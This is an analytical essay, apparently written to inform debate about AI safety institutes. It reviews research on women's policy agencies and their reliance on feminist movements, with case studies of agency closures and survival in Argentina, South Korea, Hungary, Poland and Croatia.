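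Whether an institute keeps its mandate and continues to report unwelcome findings is a better test than whether it merely survives. An institute that did both under a hostile government, with no movement behind it, would refute the claim that a movement is needed. One that lost its mandate and stopped reporting such findings despite broad support among officials, legislators and companies would count heavily against the claim that such support is enough. Showing that a movement is harmful would require comparing similar institutes with and without one, or finding a case where a minister turned against an institute because campaigners supported it.

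Carpenter's theory is easy to defend after an institute fails, since one can always say that the institute had too few supporters or the wrong ones. A fair test needs a record of its supporters from before the change of government, and the American institute has one. In December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office, Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported that the institute had backers in both parties, and that groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing Congress to make it permanent.

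## What the studies of women's policy agencies measured

The claim that a women's policy agency needs a movement behind it rests mainly on two sets of studies. The Research Network on Gender Politics and the State (RNGS) followed individual policy debates in Western democracies and recorded what the agency did and what the women's movement got. The political scientists Laurel Weldon and Mala Htun compared whole countries' policies on violence against women. Neither group set out to learn whether an agency can manage without a movement, and the RNGS researchers asked nearly the reverse, whether a movement needs an agency.

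### How the network coded a debate

*Comparative State Feminism* (1995), edited by Amy Mazur and Dorothy McBride Stetson (who later published as McBride), was the first book to compare the agencies across countries. Mazur and Stetson credited an agency with state feminism if it both contributed to policies that reduced inequality and gave movement activists a chance to influence those policies. Valiente recounts in *Developing Countries and New Democracies Matter* that every case passed to some degree except the Liga Kobiet, a women's organisation attached to the Polish communist state. Because almost every case passed, the test did little to explain why some agencies do better than others.

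RNGS used the policy debate, rather than the country, as its unit of analysis. According to *Applications to Non-Western Countries*, a page on the project's website, it did so because scholars of public policy had come to think that what happens within a policy area explains at least as much as national differences do. RNGS asked the researchers for each country to pick three debates each on job training, abortion, prostitution and political representation. They also picked one "hot issue", a matter of great national importance that was not obviously about women, such as the 35-hour working week in France. RNGS used the hot issue to check whether agencies and movements had any effect outside their usual subjects.

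For each debate the researchers classified how the state responded to the movement:

- Dual response: the state admits movement actors to the policy process and also adopts what they asked for.
- Co-optation: the state admits them but does not change the policy.
- Pre-emption: the state changes the policy but keeps them out of the process.
- No response: they get neither.

They then classified the part that the women's policy agency played:

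- Insider: the agency takes up the movement's goals and gets them into the terms in which everyone discusses the issue.
- Marginal: the agency takes up the goals but fails to change the terms of the debate.
- Non-feminist: the agency changes how people discuss the issue, but not in the movement's direction.
- Symbolic: the agency does neither.

Finland debated gender quotas in 1995 and made them law that year. The state's Council for Equality between Men and Women pushed for them, so it was either an insider or marginal. *Successful Gender Ministries* (Mcloughlin 2012), a review for the British aid ministry, reports that the council was headed by an MP committed to equality and had the support of women MPs from every party. By RNGS's definitions, this looks like an insider agency and a dual response, a pairing the network called a successful alliance. Yet in the 1970s the same council had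 played only a symbolic role. A single score for Finland would have averaged the two periods and hidden the change.

These codes involve a good deal of judgement, such as deciding whether an agency changed the terms of a national debate. RNGS checked 22 debates for agreement between coders and reported a kappa of 0.762, which is respectable on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But the coders relied on worksheets that the network's own researchers had filled in from their earlier case studies, so the figure probably shows that the coders applied the codes consistently, not that the case studies described each debate correctly.

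### The 2005 table

In *The Impact of Women's Participation and Leadership on Policy Outcomes* (2005), written for a UN meeting, Mazur published an early tally of 132 debates and warned that the results were preliminary. The table gives only percentages, and those in its bottom row add up to 105%. Five of the seven totals are simple averages of the figures for the five issue areas, so the 12 hot-issue debates count as much as the 33 on abortion.

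The rows for the separate issue areas are more usable. Multiplying each percentage by the number of debates gives approximate counts for 131 of the 132. The counts below are reconstructed this way and are not Mazur's figures. "Partial" combines co-optation and pre-emption.

| Agency's role | Dual response | Partial response | No response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 44 | 9 | 0 | 53 |
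| Symbolic | 13 | 20 | 18 | 51 |
| Marginal or non-feminist | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| All | 57 | 29 | 45 | 131 |

The movement got a dual response in 44 of the 53 debates with an insider agency (83%), but in only 13 of the 51 with a symbolic one (25%). Much of this gap probably comes from the definitions rather than from the effect of having an active ally inside the state.

To count as an insider, an agency must already have succeeded in getting the movement's terms into the debate. A debate conducted in those terms is likely to end in the movement's favour, whoever introduced them, so a high success rate among insiders is weak evidence that the agencies caused the success. A fairer comparison would put every agency that supported the movement, including those that tried and failed, against those that did not. The table does not allow exactly this comparison, because it groups marginal agencies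 with non-feminist ones. But even if all 27 of those agencies supported the movement and lost, supportive agencies would have a dual response in 44 of 80 debates, or 55%. That is still about twice the rate for symbolic agencies, so some association remains.

Agencies also choose which debates to enter. Mazur reports that they were more likely to avoid abortion than other subjects, especially under right-wing governments or when the issue was particularly contentious. If agencies stay out of debates they expect to lose, active agencies will have a better record than symbolic ones even if their involvement contributes nothing.

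The zeros in Mazur's table are also odd, and probably result from how it sorts the cases. Its columns have no place for a debate in which the agency was marginal but the movement still won something, or in which an insider agency's side won nothing. Read literally, the table shows movements gaining something in 33 of the 51 debates where the agency was symbolic, but in none of the 27 where it was marginal or non-feminist. A non-feminist agency might harm a movement, but it is hard to believe that an agency that tries to help and fails is so much worse than one that does nothing.

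These figures don't directly show whether an agency needs a movement. RNGS scored each debate by what the movement gained from it, and had no separate group of debates in which an agency acted in a country without a movement.

### Did stronger movements have better allies?

Mazur's comparison of the fully successful alliances with the complete failures comes closest to testing that question. Mazur looked at three sets of factors: the movement's resources, the agency's design and the policy environment. The movement's resources appeared to be the least important of the three, although one would expect them to matter a lot if agencies depend on movements.

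Alliances formed whether a movement was growing, consolidating or in decline. On job training, no feature of the movement showed a compelling pattern. On abortion and political representation, success was more common when activists agreed with each other, gave the issue high priority and were close to left-wing parties. Mazur is inconsistent on prostitution, reporting no compelling pattern in one passage but saying in another that agencies tended to be symbolic when feminists disagreed over whether prostitution was oppression or work. Whether activists agree and prioritize the issue may therefore matter more than the movement's size or momentum. Agreement matters because an agency has no clear demand to take into government when its outside allies contradict each other.

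The policy environment mattered more, though differently for each subject. In the prostitution debates, the Left was in power in 10 of the 12 successful alliances, and in 11 the movement's demands were compatible with what policymakers already thought. On abortion, the Left was in power in well over half of the successes and only one of the failures. These results give some support to the sceptics who think a sympathetic party explains the successes. But on political representation, the Left was in power more often when alliances failed (75%) than when they succeeded (50%), excluding cases inside left-wing parties.

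Job training was the hardest of the four subjects for agencies. Unions and employers dominated it, and five of the six failures occurred where they kept everyone else out. In France, Italy and Spain, femocrats and activists responded by building a separate network on equal employment. It had some indirect influence, mostly on how officials carried out training policy, but it did not change the main debate. Mazur found that agencies failed more often than they succeeded where such a network existed.

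No single design predicted success either. Nearly all the successful agencies in the abortion and prostitution debates had their own staff and budget, but there was no such pattern in the debates on job training and political representation. In the three hot-issue debates with an insider agency, money and staff did not seem to matter, but all three agencies had feminist leaders and were close to power. Advice on how broad an agency's remit should be has also changed. Goetz notes that Stetson and Mazur originally singled out broad responsibility across government as a source of influence. By 2012, McBride and Mazur were telling the World Bank that several single-issue agencies can be more effective in some countries than one large ministry.

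Movements often gained something without the agency's help. Mazur says this happened in nearly a third of debates, but that figure depends on the faulty totals. The reconstructed counts give 33 of 131, or about a quarter. On the hot issues, the movement got at least part of what it wanted in 11 of the 12 debates, and in eight of those, two-thirds of the 12, the agency was symbolic. Mazur still ranks these issues last because only one of the debates ended in a fully successful alliance.

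Activists without an agency's help found other allies, including women MPs on the left and right, party leaders, and men in important posts within the policy area. In several prostitution debates, the movement got the policy it wanted without an ally's help because the government, often a right-wing one, happened to want the same thing. RNGS could still record this as a success for the movement, so its counts overstate how often both movements and agencies caused a policy.

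These findings count against the claim, for which RNGS is sometimes cited, that a strong movement makes an agency effective. They are weaker evidence that movements are irrelevant to agencies, because RNGS studied rich democracies during and after the wave of feminist organising that began around 1970, and all of them had a women's movement of some kind. Whether the movement was growing or shrinking apparently made little difference in those countries, but the results might be different in a country with no movement at all.

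RNGS also had trouble measuring a movement's strength. It wanted to use opinion polls to measure public sympathy for the movement's goals. The World Values Survey seemed the best source, but its results for France differed from those of reputable national surveys by as much as 20%, and no comparable polls covered all the countries and periods. The researchers dropped this measure and kept those for activism and for movement members' place in established institutions. The dataset therefore has no usable information on public sympathy, which advocates of an AI movement think would make a minister hesitate.

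### The final results

The network's concluding book, McBride and Mazur's *The Politics of State Feminism* (2010), covers 13 democracies in Europe and North America from the 1960s to the early 2000s, with a final dataset of 130 debates. McBride and Mazur analysed the debates using ordinal regression and qualitative comparative analysis, and added case studies to trace how causes worked. Ordinal regression estimates how much a factor, such as a left-wing government, changes the odds of a better outcome when outcomes are ranked. Qualitative comparative analysis codes each factor as present or absent and identifies the combinations that accompany success, which makes it useful when different combinations may lead to the same result.

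Researchers can also use each method to correct the other. With 130 cases and many possible causes, a regression can easily miss a factor that matters only in combination with another. Qualitative comparative analysis can find such combinations, but with few cases of each kind, it may also find some that arose by chance.

McBride and Mazur found no single explanation for movements' success. Neither a movement's resources, political opportunities, the Left nor an alliance with an agency reliably got movements what they wanted. Agencies "may help from time to time" but "are not necessary", according to an excerpt that RNGS published. Their usual role was "one of back-up". Agencies made the difference when policymaking was closed to outsiders, the governing majority was unsympathetic, or officials were hostile to the movement's ideas. Otherwise, movements could usually succeed on their own.

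In 2005 Mazur called the agencies' role "crucial, but not definitive" and thought that the policy environment mattered most. The fuller analysis in 2010 found that the agencies served as a backup, and that neither the policy environment nor left-wing support, administrative resources or the strength of the movement predicted how active they would be. Like the earlier work, it found that movement resources mattered little, and it found no blueprint for a good agency.

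The back-up role had some precedent in the earlier results. In the abortion debates, insider agencies were found more often where policymaking was closed. An agency is already part of the government, so it can raise a movement's demands when activists have no access to policymakers. This helps the movement but offers much less to an agency looking for protection, since in these findings the agency is the one giving help.

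McBride and Mazur found that most of the agencies supported movement goals that challenged existing policy. Many of those agencies also helped to change the terms of debate, and few agencies worked against the movement's aims. This is evidence that a government office can represent people outside the state and will not always side with its employer, at least in countries where femocrats had civil service jobs and a movement watching them.

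The World Bank paper turned the results into advice. According to Mcloughlin's summary, ministries that can propose policy and are close to the centre of government have an advantage, as do agencies whose directors care about equality and have good political connections. A capable director near the centre of power can make up for a small budget. When an issue is a top priority for the whole movement, and not only for the groups in that debate, agency leaders often use the movement's support to intervene. A movement could plausibly help an AI institute in this way, but its members would have to care about the particular decision the institute faces, not just be alarmed about AI in general.

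### Valiente's objections

Valiente reviewed the research in 2007, before the network's final book, and thought it had suffered from ignoring developing countries and new democracies. Part of the criticism concerned RNGS's definition of state feminism, which required an agency to promote the movement's demands and help its members into the policy process. A movement that is young or has no position on an issue may have no demands to promote. Progressive reforms have also come from coalitions without movement members. If an agency belonged to such a coalition, Valiente would call the result state feminism, but RNGS would not.

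This objection matters greatly for the comparison with AI institutes, because an agency that wins reforms without a movement is the counterexample sceptics need. A researcher using the RNGS definition could read every successful case without finding one.

In another respect, Valiente thinks the network's test was too lenient. The network followed each debate only as far as the policy decision, so an agency could get full credit for a law that nobody enforced. Under Valiente's own definition, an agency qualifies if it helps to produce policies that benefit women, or some groups of women, and if those policies take effect to a significant extent. The agency does not have to help the movement, though Valiente treats doing so as a mark of the most active agencies.

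Agencies and movements are also often hard to separate. Many agencies subsidise women's groups or pay them to run services, and the groups may shape their demands to suit the agency. Activists who live on state contracts find it risky to protest against the officials who award the contracts. People also move between the two, as when a government demotes or closes an agency and some of its staff go to work for women's organisations. In such places, a statistical link between an active movement and an active agency could mean that the movement strengthened the agency, that the agency paid for the movement, or that the same people ran both. Valiente suggests thinking of women's activism as a continuum across the state and society instead of two separate things.

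Valiente was also surprised that the network found so little effect of budgets and staff, because the agencies usually have very broad mandates. Studies of the rest of the world regularly describe shortages of money and staff as a chronic handicap. The difference may again arise because the network studied a narrow range of cases. Perhaps most agencies in rich democracies have enough money to take part in a debate, and more money may not give them more influence, whereas an agency with almost no money is worse off.

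RNGS and many other scholars found that agency directors from the feminist movement tended to help. But in some new democracies, directors with no record of activism pushed reforms through because they understood the bureaucracy and knew the right politicians. Valiente does not conclude that movements are dispensable, however, and notes that scholars studying all types of country stress the movement's pressure behind some of the agencies' most energetic campaigns.

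### Policies on violence against women

Weldon and Htun's studies give stronger support to the case for a movement. Weldon's *Protest, Policy, and the Problem of Violence against Women* (2002) compared policies in 36 democracies. According to Mazur, Weldon argued that movements and women's policy agencies can represent women as elected officials do, and Weldon too used the idea of a triangle of empowerment. Weldon found that governments did most about violence against women in countries that had both a strong autonomous movement and an effective agency. Each seemed to make the other more useful. This result comes closest in the literature to the premise that agencies achieve most in alliance with a movement.

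Weldon's result fits only loosely with the RNGS finding that agencies were a back-up. If movement and agency strengthen each other, a movement should gain most from an agency when it is already strong, whereas a back-up is most valuable when things are going badly. Both could be right, because the studies measured different outcomes. Weldon counted what governments did about one problem, while RNGS asked who won particular arguments on several.

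Htun and Weldon (2012), in *The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change*, extended the comparison to 70 countries between 1975 and 2005. They scored how much each government did to address violence against women, including services for victims, legal reform, training and prevention. They counted a movement as autonomous if its organisations governed themselves and did not answer to a party, a union or the state. Feminist mobilisation in civil society explained the differences between countries, while left-wing parties, women in government and national wealth did not.

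*Feminist mobilisation and progressive policy change* (Weldon and Htun, 2013), an article for development workers, puts this less strongly. It describes feminist activism as "the most important and consistent factor", with a bigger role than parties, women legislators or wealth, so those may still matter somewhat. Either way, the result is a ranking of causes, and the top-ranked cause is not necessarily indispensable. A country could presumably still adopt a decent policy without a strong movement.

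The sample covers seventy countries over three decades, so it must include many places and periods with little or no independent feminist organising. Researchers can therefore compare having a movement with not having one, which they could not do with the RNGS sample. That may be why movements look so powerful in these studies, while their resources look so unimportant in the RNGS studies.

Weldon and Htun give three reasons why autonomy matters. First, when women meet as women to discuss their priorities, they find that violence is a common problem, which each might otherwise have thought private. Second, an independent feminist organisation can make such an issue a priority more easily than a body with other business can. Third, legislators find it hard to take up violence without a broader mobilisation behind them, because action on it often challenges accepted roles for men and women.

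The last reason is political cover, which any official with an unpopular cause would want. The first two depend on what a movement's members know from their own lives. They explain why feminists were the ones to raise the issue of violence, but they would not apply to every movement on every subject.

Violence against women may therefore be an unusually favourable case. Htun and Weldon's later book, *The Logics of Gender Justice* (2018), compares several areas of women's rights and argues that their politics differ. Autonomous movements were central to policy on violence, but family law depended heavily on the relationship between the state and religion. RNGS had also found that the subject of a debate mattered a great deal, arguably more than the country. Anyone applying these results to another field has to say which women's issue that field resembles.

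Causation may also run from policy to movement. A government that pays for shelters and crisis centres gives work to activists and may strengthen the movement, as Valiente's point about subsidies suggests. Following countries over time reduces this problem but cannot remove it entirely.

### Policy success and survival

None of these studies uses an agency's survival as the outcome to be explained. The network's data score an agency on its part in a particular debate, and that score stays the same even if a government closed the agency the following year. If an agency had closed before a debate began, researchers could code only its successor, if it had one. This could mislead anyone looking for advice. If hostile governments tend to abolish the agencies that oppose them most openly, those agencies would be missing from later debates. The outspoken agencies that remained, probably under friendlier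 governments, would make speaking out look safer than it is.

Weldon and Htun treat an effective women's policy agency as one possible cause of good policy, never as the outcome. They found that autonomous movements had a lasting effect by getting feminist ideas into international norms. They write that strong domestic movements then used international and regional agreements to put pressure on their own governments. Such an agreement can outlast a hostile minister, but that is different from keeping a particular office open with its staff and mandate intact.

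The literature contains scattered remarks on whether agencies survive. McBride and Mazur told the World Bank that some right-wing governments had deprived agencies of resources or eliminated them while others had kept and supported them, so the party in power doesn't reliably predict an agency's survival. Valiente notes that many countries have set up agencies and soon dismantled them, and that frequent changes of government bring new directors, insecure staff and no long-term policy. The RNGS researchers had left political instability out of their explanations, which is understandable for Western Europe and North America in the decades they covered.

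Interest in the question has grown since. *Editor's Note 22 (3)* (Mazur 2024) introduced a set of articles on state feminism during democratic backsliding. In the opening essay, Summer Forester and Mazur wrote that the agencies had become targets of the extreme right and anti-democratic movements. One contributor, Candice Ortbals, examined how the Spanish party Vox attacks equality bodies in its campaigns. Forester and Mazur described what happens to agencies under anti-democratic governments as an emerging research agenda, nearly 30 years after the network began.

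## What happens to women's policy agencies when governments change

By 2018, 192 countries had a women's policy agency, according to "Feminist governance", an article by the political scientist Marian Sawer in Social Europe (2023). But *The New Global Struggle Over Gender, Rights, and Family Values* (Brechenmacher 2025) reports that 13 European Union member states, nearly half, downgraded their gender equality bodies or gave them lower priority between 2012 and 2018. Survival is the easiest of the four measures of success to meet, because a government that cuts an agency's staff and makes it a minor unit of the family ministry still has an agency.

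McBride and Mazur told the World Bank that the party in power does not reliably predict how an agency will fare. Even left-wing governments do not always agree with the positions their agencies take. The agency's closeness to the previous government may be a better warning sign. Mcloughlin cites a study of Chile's women's office, SERNAM, whose director had a seat in the cabinet. Chile did better than Argentina on domestic violence, partly because of SERNAM's influence inside government. But a UN study that Mcloughlin also summarises found that political closeness can leave an agency vulnerable when the government changes.

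Agencies can also shrink without a hostile government. According to the articles on state feminism that Mazur introduced in 2024, France's women's ministry under Yvette Roudy, from 1981 to 1986, had more resources than any of its successors. France later downgraded its women's agencies at about the same time as it created a single authority for all forms of discrimination.

Daverio (2026), in *Retroceso de género en Argentina*, borrows from the political scientist Michael Bauer and colleagues a list of four ways to dismantle a policy. It works for agencies too:

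- Active dismantling: the government openly abolishes the agency.
- Arena shifting: it hands the agency's work to another body or level of government, where fewer people notice what happens to it.
- Default: it lets the work run down without announcing any decision.
- Symbolic action: it announces that it will dismantle the agency but changes little.

### Argentina

Argentina created its Ministry of Women, Genders and Diversity in 2019. Javier Milei campaigned against feminism and the state's gender equality bodies as part of a "cultural battle", and closed the ministry after becoming president in December 2023. Its work passed to an undersecretariat in a new Ministry of Human Capital, according to International IDEA's *Argentina's gender equality agenda under siege* (2024).

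In June 2024 the government also dissolved the undersecretariat, the last national body devoted to gender policy, calling it politicised and saying it had failed to end gender violence (International IDEA, *Government dissolves gender violence protection office*, 2024). According to the justice minister, 85% of the old ministry's staff had lost their jobs by July, and the rest would move to a family protection office (Buenos Aires Times, *Justice Ministry says 85% of workers at ex-Women's Ministry now 'dismissed'*, 2024).

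A strong movement is not enough to save an agency. Argentina's women's ministry closed even though the country has one of the world's best-known feminist movements. Ni Una Menos ("Not One Less") began there in 2015 as a protest against the killing of women. It could still bring a crowd onto the streets in 2026, two and a half years after the ministry closed, according to Perfil's *Ni Una Menos, a 11 años* (2026).

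Milei's party had only a small minority in Congress, but closing the ministry did not require a vote there. Daverio describes how the government largely avoided Congress in its first year by using an emergency decree, ministerial resolutions and one sweeping law. New abortion restrictions did go to Congress, and Brechenmacher reports that political opposition had stalled them by mid-2025. The movement and the president were the same in both cases, so the need for a vote may explain the different results, although abortion also directly affects far more people than a ministry does.

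A movement can protect an agency by making its closure embarrassing only if the minister wants to avoid a row. In Argentina, Milei had promised voters a fight with feminists, so protests against the closure probably didn't lose him support among the people who had voted for that fight.

The consequences of the closure are harder to establish than the closure itself. Daverio concludes that the government set back the protection of women's rights by thirty years. ABC Color's *El clima político en Argentina contribuye al recrudecimiento de la violencia machista* (2026) reports that in November 2026 feminist organisations linked a rise in violence against women to the end of prevention and support programmes, and to hate speech and the political climate. They may be right, but a rise after the cuts does not show that the cuts caused it.

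### South Korea

South Korea created its gender ministry in 2001, and Yoon Suk Yeol made abolishing it one of his main pledges in the 2022 presidential election. Women's groups accused him of courting young men who resented feminism. In October 2022 his new government published a plan to close the ministry and give its work to a headquarters inside the health and welfare ministry. Within days, a coalition created to prevent the abolition held a press conference near the presidential office.

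Unlike Milei, President Yoon needed the legislature's approval, because abolishing a South Korean ministry requires amending the Government Organization Act. The opposition Democratic Party had a majority in the National Assembly, and the amendment failed. The party's landslide in the April 2024 election ended any realistic hope of reviving it. Staff at the ministry were relieved, according to Asia Business Daily's *With a Crushing Defeat in the General Election*.

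The government then did what it could without a new law. When the minister resigned in February 2024, the president left the post empty. A presidential official said this showed the president's intention "at the administrative level", as Choi (2024) reports in *S. Korea's gender Ministry on course for disbandment*. The departing minister had called abolition "obvious" on taking office. In August the vice-minister, who was now running the ministry, told a parliamentary committee "I agree with the abolition", according to Asia Business Daily's *In the 'Minister Vacancy' Crisis*. The ministry's total budget rose by about 10% in 2024, but the increase masked drastic government cuts to funding for gender equality, youth and preventing violence against women.

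The law protected the ministry's existence but not its leadership or priorities. In Bauer's terms, abolition turned out to be symbolic action, accompanied by some dismantling by default.

The journalist Yoon Min-sik (2025), in *Gender Equality Ministry expected to get a boost under President Lee*, credits both the movement and the opposition Democratic Party with saving the ministry. The movement was well organised. Korean Women's Associations United, a coalition founded in 1987, had helped end the patriarchal family registry in 2008 and win quotas for women in politics, according to International Policy Digest's *How South Korean Feminists Are Resisting the Conservative Tide*. But it was the Democratic Party's votes that blocked the amendment. If the president's party had held a majority, the ministry would probably have closed, even with the same movement behind it.

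The movement may still have mattered earlier, by giving the opposition party a reason not to trade away a small ministry for something it wanted more. The party went into the 2024 election promising to strengthen the ministry, and a researcher at the National Assembly's research service said afterwards that women in their twenties had voted overwhelmingly for the opposition. This makes it plausible that the movement and the party worked together, but it does not show what the party would have done alone.

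South Korea's movement was also not fully independent of the ministry it defended. Amnesty International says in *Save gender equality ministry in South Korea*, its petition against abolition, that the ministry supported more than 200 civil society organisations, including many of the largest women's groups. An agency that funds such groups gives them an obvious reason to defend it, but if the government closes it anyway, they lose money when they need it most.

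### Hungary, Poland and Croatia

*Reconfiguring State–Movement Relations in the Context of De-democratization* (Krizsán and Roggeband, 2021) compares three newer EU members whose governments turned against gender equality or became more open to its opponents.

Hungary had the weakest movement of the three, with almost no grassroots following, and a small department for gender equality inside the social affairs ministry. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, so even a statute would not have protected the department. The new government shrank it, moved it under the official for family and population policy, and stopped convening the council through which feminist groups had met ministers. Feminists responded with more disruptive protests than before, including demonstrations in 2012 over domestic violence that attracted some right-wing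 women MPs. But years of hostile audits, blacklists and attacks in government media weakened them, and several formal organisations had closed by 2016.

Poland's feminist movement was much stronger. The Law and Justice party won a majority in 2015, and the next year the government merged the equal treatment office with the office for civil society, leaving a body that dealt only with civil society. Thirteen expert advisers resigned in protest, without effect. Protests against abortion restrictions, which at times drew more than 150,000 people, repeatedly made the government withdraw proposals. That success was temporary, because in 2020 the Constitutional Tribunal imposed a near-total ban, which needed no vote in parliament.

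In Poland and Argentina, opponents could stop or delay a law on abortion but not the loss of a women's policy office. A bill gives campaigners a text to oppose, a date to march on, and legislators who have to vote in public, whereas a government reorganisation may be over before most people have heard of the office. Leicht's claim that broad coalitions are good at stopping things seemed to suggest that a movement could save an AI institute from abolition, but these two cases make that less likely.

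Croatia's two main bodies, an ombudsperson for gender equality and a government equality office, date from 2003 and 2004 and are based on an equality act. Feminist experts led both at first and worked closely with a mature movement with strongholds outside the capital. Both bodies were still in place in 2021, after an economic crisis and several changes of government, but their allies had lost ground. From 2011, governments increasingly invited conservative groups to the same consultations as feminists and presented themselves as neutral. In 2016 the government halved the budget of the foundation that funded human rights organisations, and in 2019 a call for counselling centres for victims of violence excluded the groups that ran women's shelters.

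### Comparing the cases

The table sets these five cases side by side, in the order in which the trouble began.

| Case | Legal position | Movement | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, from 2010 | A department that ministers could reorganise | Weak | Shrank it and put it under family policy | Several feminist groups closed |
| Croatia, from 2011 | Equality act | Strong | Kept both bodies but gave their opponents more say | Both bodies survived, with weaker allies |
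| Poland, 2016 | An office that the government could merge | Strong | Merged it and dropped gender equality from its work | Protests stopped abortion bills but not the merger |
| South Korea, 2022–2025 | Abolition needed a vote in parliament | Strong, partly funded by the ministry | Proposed abolition, left the minister's post empty | A new government expanded the ministry |
| Argentina, 2023–2024 | The president could close it by decree | Strong | Closed the ministry, then its successor | Most of the staff lost their jobs |

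Two of the four agencies with a strong movement survived, and the one with a weak movement did not. These cases are consistent with the claim that an agency needs a movement to survive a hostile government, but they barely test it, because only one of the agencies had a weak movement.

Whether the government needed a hostile legislature's consent fits the results better. In Argentina, Hungary and Poland, the government could act alone or had a majority, and the agency lost its function or was abolished. In South Korea, the government could not act alone and lacked a majority, and the ministry survived. Croatia provides little evidence on this point because its governments left the offices in place and never tested the equality act. Codification probably helps much more when the next government lacks a majority than when it has one.

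These cases are not a random sample, because abolitions and public threats of abolition attract more attention from journalists, campaigners and scholars than agencies that pass quietly from one government to the next. Krizsán and Roggeband chose their countries because attacks on gender equality had intensified there, and used them to illustrate an argument rather than to compare causes systematically. The table therefore cannot show how often agencies survive or how much a movement improves their chances. Brechenmacher's figure for the EU is closer to a rate, but it covers everything from abolition to mild neglect and does not separate countries with strong movements from the rest.

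### Restoring an agency

South Korea's ministry survived and grew stronger. President Yoon's impeachment led to an early election in June 2025, which the Democratic Party's Lee Jae-myung won after promising to expand the ministry. From October it had a new name and a stronger role in coordinating equality policy across government, according to Asia Business Daily. The ministry, now called the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family Affairs in English, announced the change as a revision of the Government Organization Act, the same law that had protected it. A year later it was planning a system for companies to disclose data on equality at work, and wanted to double the number of investigators trained to avoid causing victims further harm, from 2,500 to 5,000, according to Jung (2026) in *Gender ministry to focus on tangible improvements for everyday life*.

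In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro replaced the women's agency with a ministry centred on the family, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva reversed this when he returned to power in 2023. Bohn and Levy described how Lula's party had worked closely with the women's movement during its earlier years in office.

A movement might therefore matter more for restoring an agency than for saving it. It can keep calling for an agency while a party is in opposition and get that demand into the party's manifesto, which takes patience more than power over the sitting government. But in both countries the agency recovered when a party that already supported it won the presidency, so the sceptics' explanation, that a sympathetic party made the difference, fits just as well. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a party that had not supported the agency restored it under pressure from a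 movement.

Winning an election does not restore everything, either. Law and Justice had begun withdrawing Poland from the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women. The next government stopped the withdrawal, but religious conservatives in its coalition blocked attempts to ease the abortion ban. Experienced staff are also hard to replace quickly. If a future Argentine president reopens the ministry, most of the people who knew how to run it will have spent years working elsewhere.

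### Agencies with opposite aims

A government that dislikes an agency's purpose may find it more useful to change that purpose than to close the agency. Türkiye did this in 2011, when it replaced its Ministry of Women and Family with a Ministry of Family and Social Policies. Brechenmacher lists Bolsonaro's Brazil, Hungary, El Salvador and Senegal among those that followed its example. Such a ministry may still run programmes for women, but it tends to treat them as mothers and wives rather than as people with a claim to equality.

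Hungary shows how little of a women's policy agency may be left after a change of government. The government appointed a commissioner in 2012 to identify what kept women out of work, but according to Krizsán and Roggeband, gender equality never came up during the commissioner's mandate. In 2013 a conservative women's coalition took the feminists' place at the European Institute for Gender Equality, the EU's research agency on the subject. On paper, Hungary still had an office for women's policy and a women's organisation to represent civil society. An AI safety institute that a government kept open mainly to promote its own AI companies would be in a similar position.

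Governments can replace the movement as well as the agency. Polish officials said openly that they wanted to develop conservative organisations, and the government created an institute to distribute grants. In 2019 none of its grants went to an organisation working on women's rights, LGBTQ rights or migration. After the 2016 protests, the Justice Ministry stopped funding groups that helped victims of domestic violence and gave the work to organisations closer to the government's values, some connected to the Church. A feminist movement that relied on state money was therefore easy to punish for protesting.

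Krizsán and Roggeband conclude that the older research on state feminism focused on agencies and women's movements, mostly assumed that the state was at least willing to listen, and paid too little attention to organised opponents of gender equality. These opponents now compete with feminists for funding, seats in consultations and public support. Where they ally with the government, as in Hungary and Poland, feminists face opposition from both. Krizsán and Roggeband therefore doubt that cooperating with officials is always a movement's best strategy, and think that groups with local members and experience of protest cope better when officials stop listening.

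Sawer dates coordinated opposition to the mid-1990s, when the Beijing conference was giving women's agencies their greatest international backing. The Vatican objected to the word "gender" in the conference's agreement. The American religious right joined in and sought allies of other faiths, and in 2015 Belarus, Egypt and Qatar launched a group of governments at the UN to defend the traditional family. Feminists' success in international bodies also let their opponents attack equality rules as foreign interference. Weldon and Htun had praised international norms as a lasting achievement that movements could use against their own governments, but Sawer's account suggests that the same norms can be a liability under a nationalist government. They had little effect in South Korea, where a UN committee urged President Yoon in June 2024 to drop the abolition plan and appoint a minister. The post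 was still vacant a year later.

### Research on agencies under democratic decline

Some scholars hope that the agencies can help protect democracy. In one of the articles that Mazur introduced, Weldon compares 70 countries at four points between 1975 and 2005. Countries with a women's policy agency scored about four points higher on a 21-point scale of democracy, after controlling for the strength of their autonomous feminist movements, and a strong autonomous movement was associated with about two more points. Weldon says the two together account for about a third of the variation in democracy, though the article's table gives 27%. Weldon calls the analysis preliminary, and the causation may run the other way, since democratic governments are probably more willing to create agencies and tolerate movements. The data also end in 2005, before most of the closures described here.

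Weldon thinks alliances between feminists inside and outside the state matter more than ever, but also that researchers know too little about how the backlash affects the agencies. Weldon believes the attacks at least show the agencies had an effect, because nobody would bother to dismantle an office that made no difference. This doesn't hold as a general rule, since Milei's government was cutting much of the state, and President Yoon could gain votes by threatening the gender ministry whether or not it had achieved much.

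The largest recent survey produced more positive results. In 2021 Mazur sent questionnaires to the main national agency in 56 of the 57 member states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which includes North America and Central Asia. The 42 agencies that replied gave 183 examples of policy success, and each reported success in at least one of four areas. But the officials in charge supplied the answers and had good reason to describe their work favourably, and the survey could not include agencies that governments had already abolished.

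## Whether the comparison carries over: lessons from technical agencies

A women's policy agency advances a group's claims on the state, while an AI safety institute finds out what an AI system can do. Someone who runs an institute could therefore object that evidence about these agencies has little to do with them. The objection has some force, but not all the differences between the two kinds of body support it.

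### Purpose, beneficiaries and opponents

A women's agency takes many of its goals from the women's movement, but an AI safety institute has less need of a movement to supply them. It does not need activists to tell it whether a model can write working malware, and people will trust its answer less if they suspect that campaigners influenced it.

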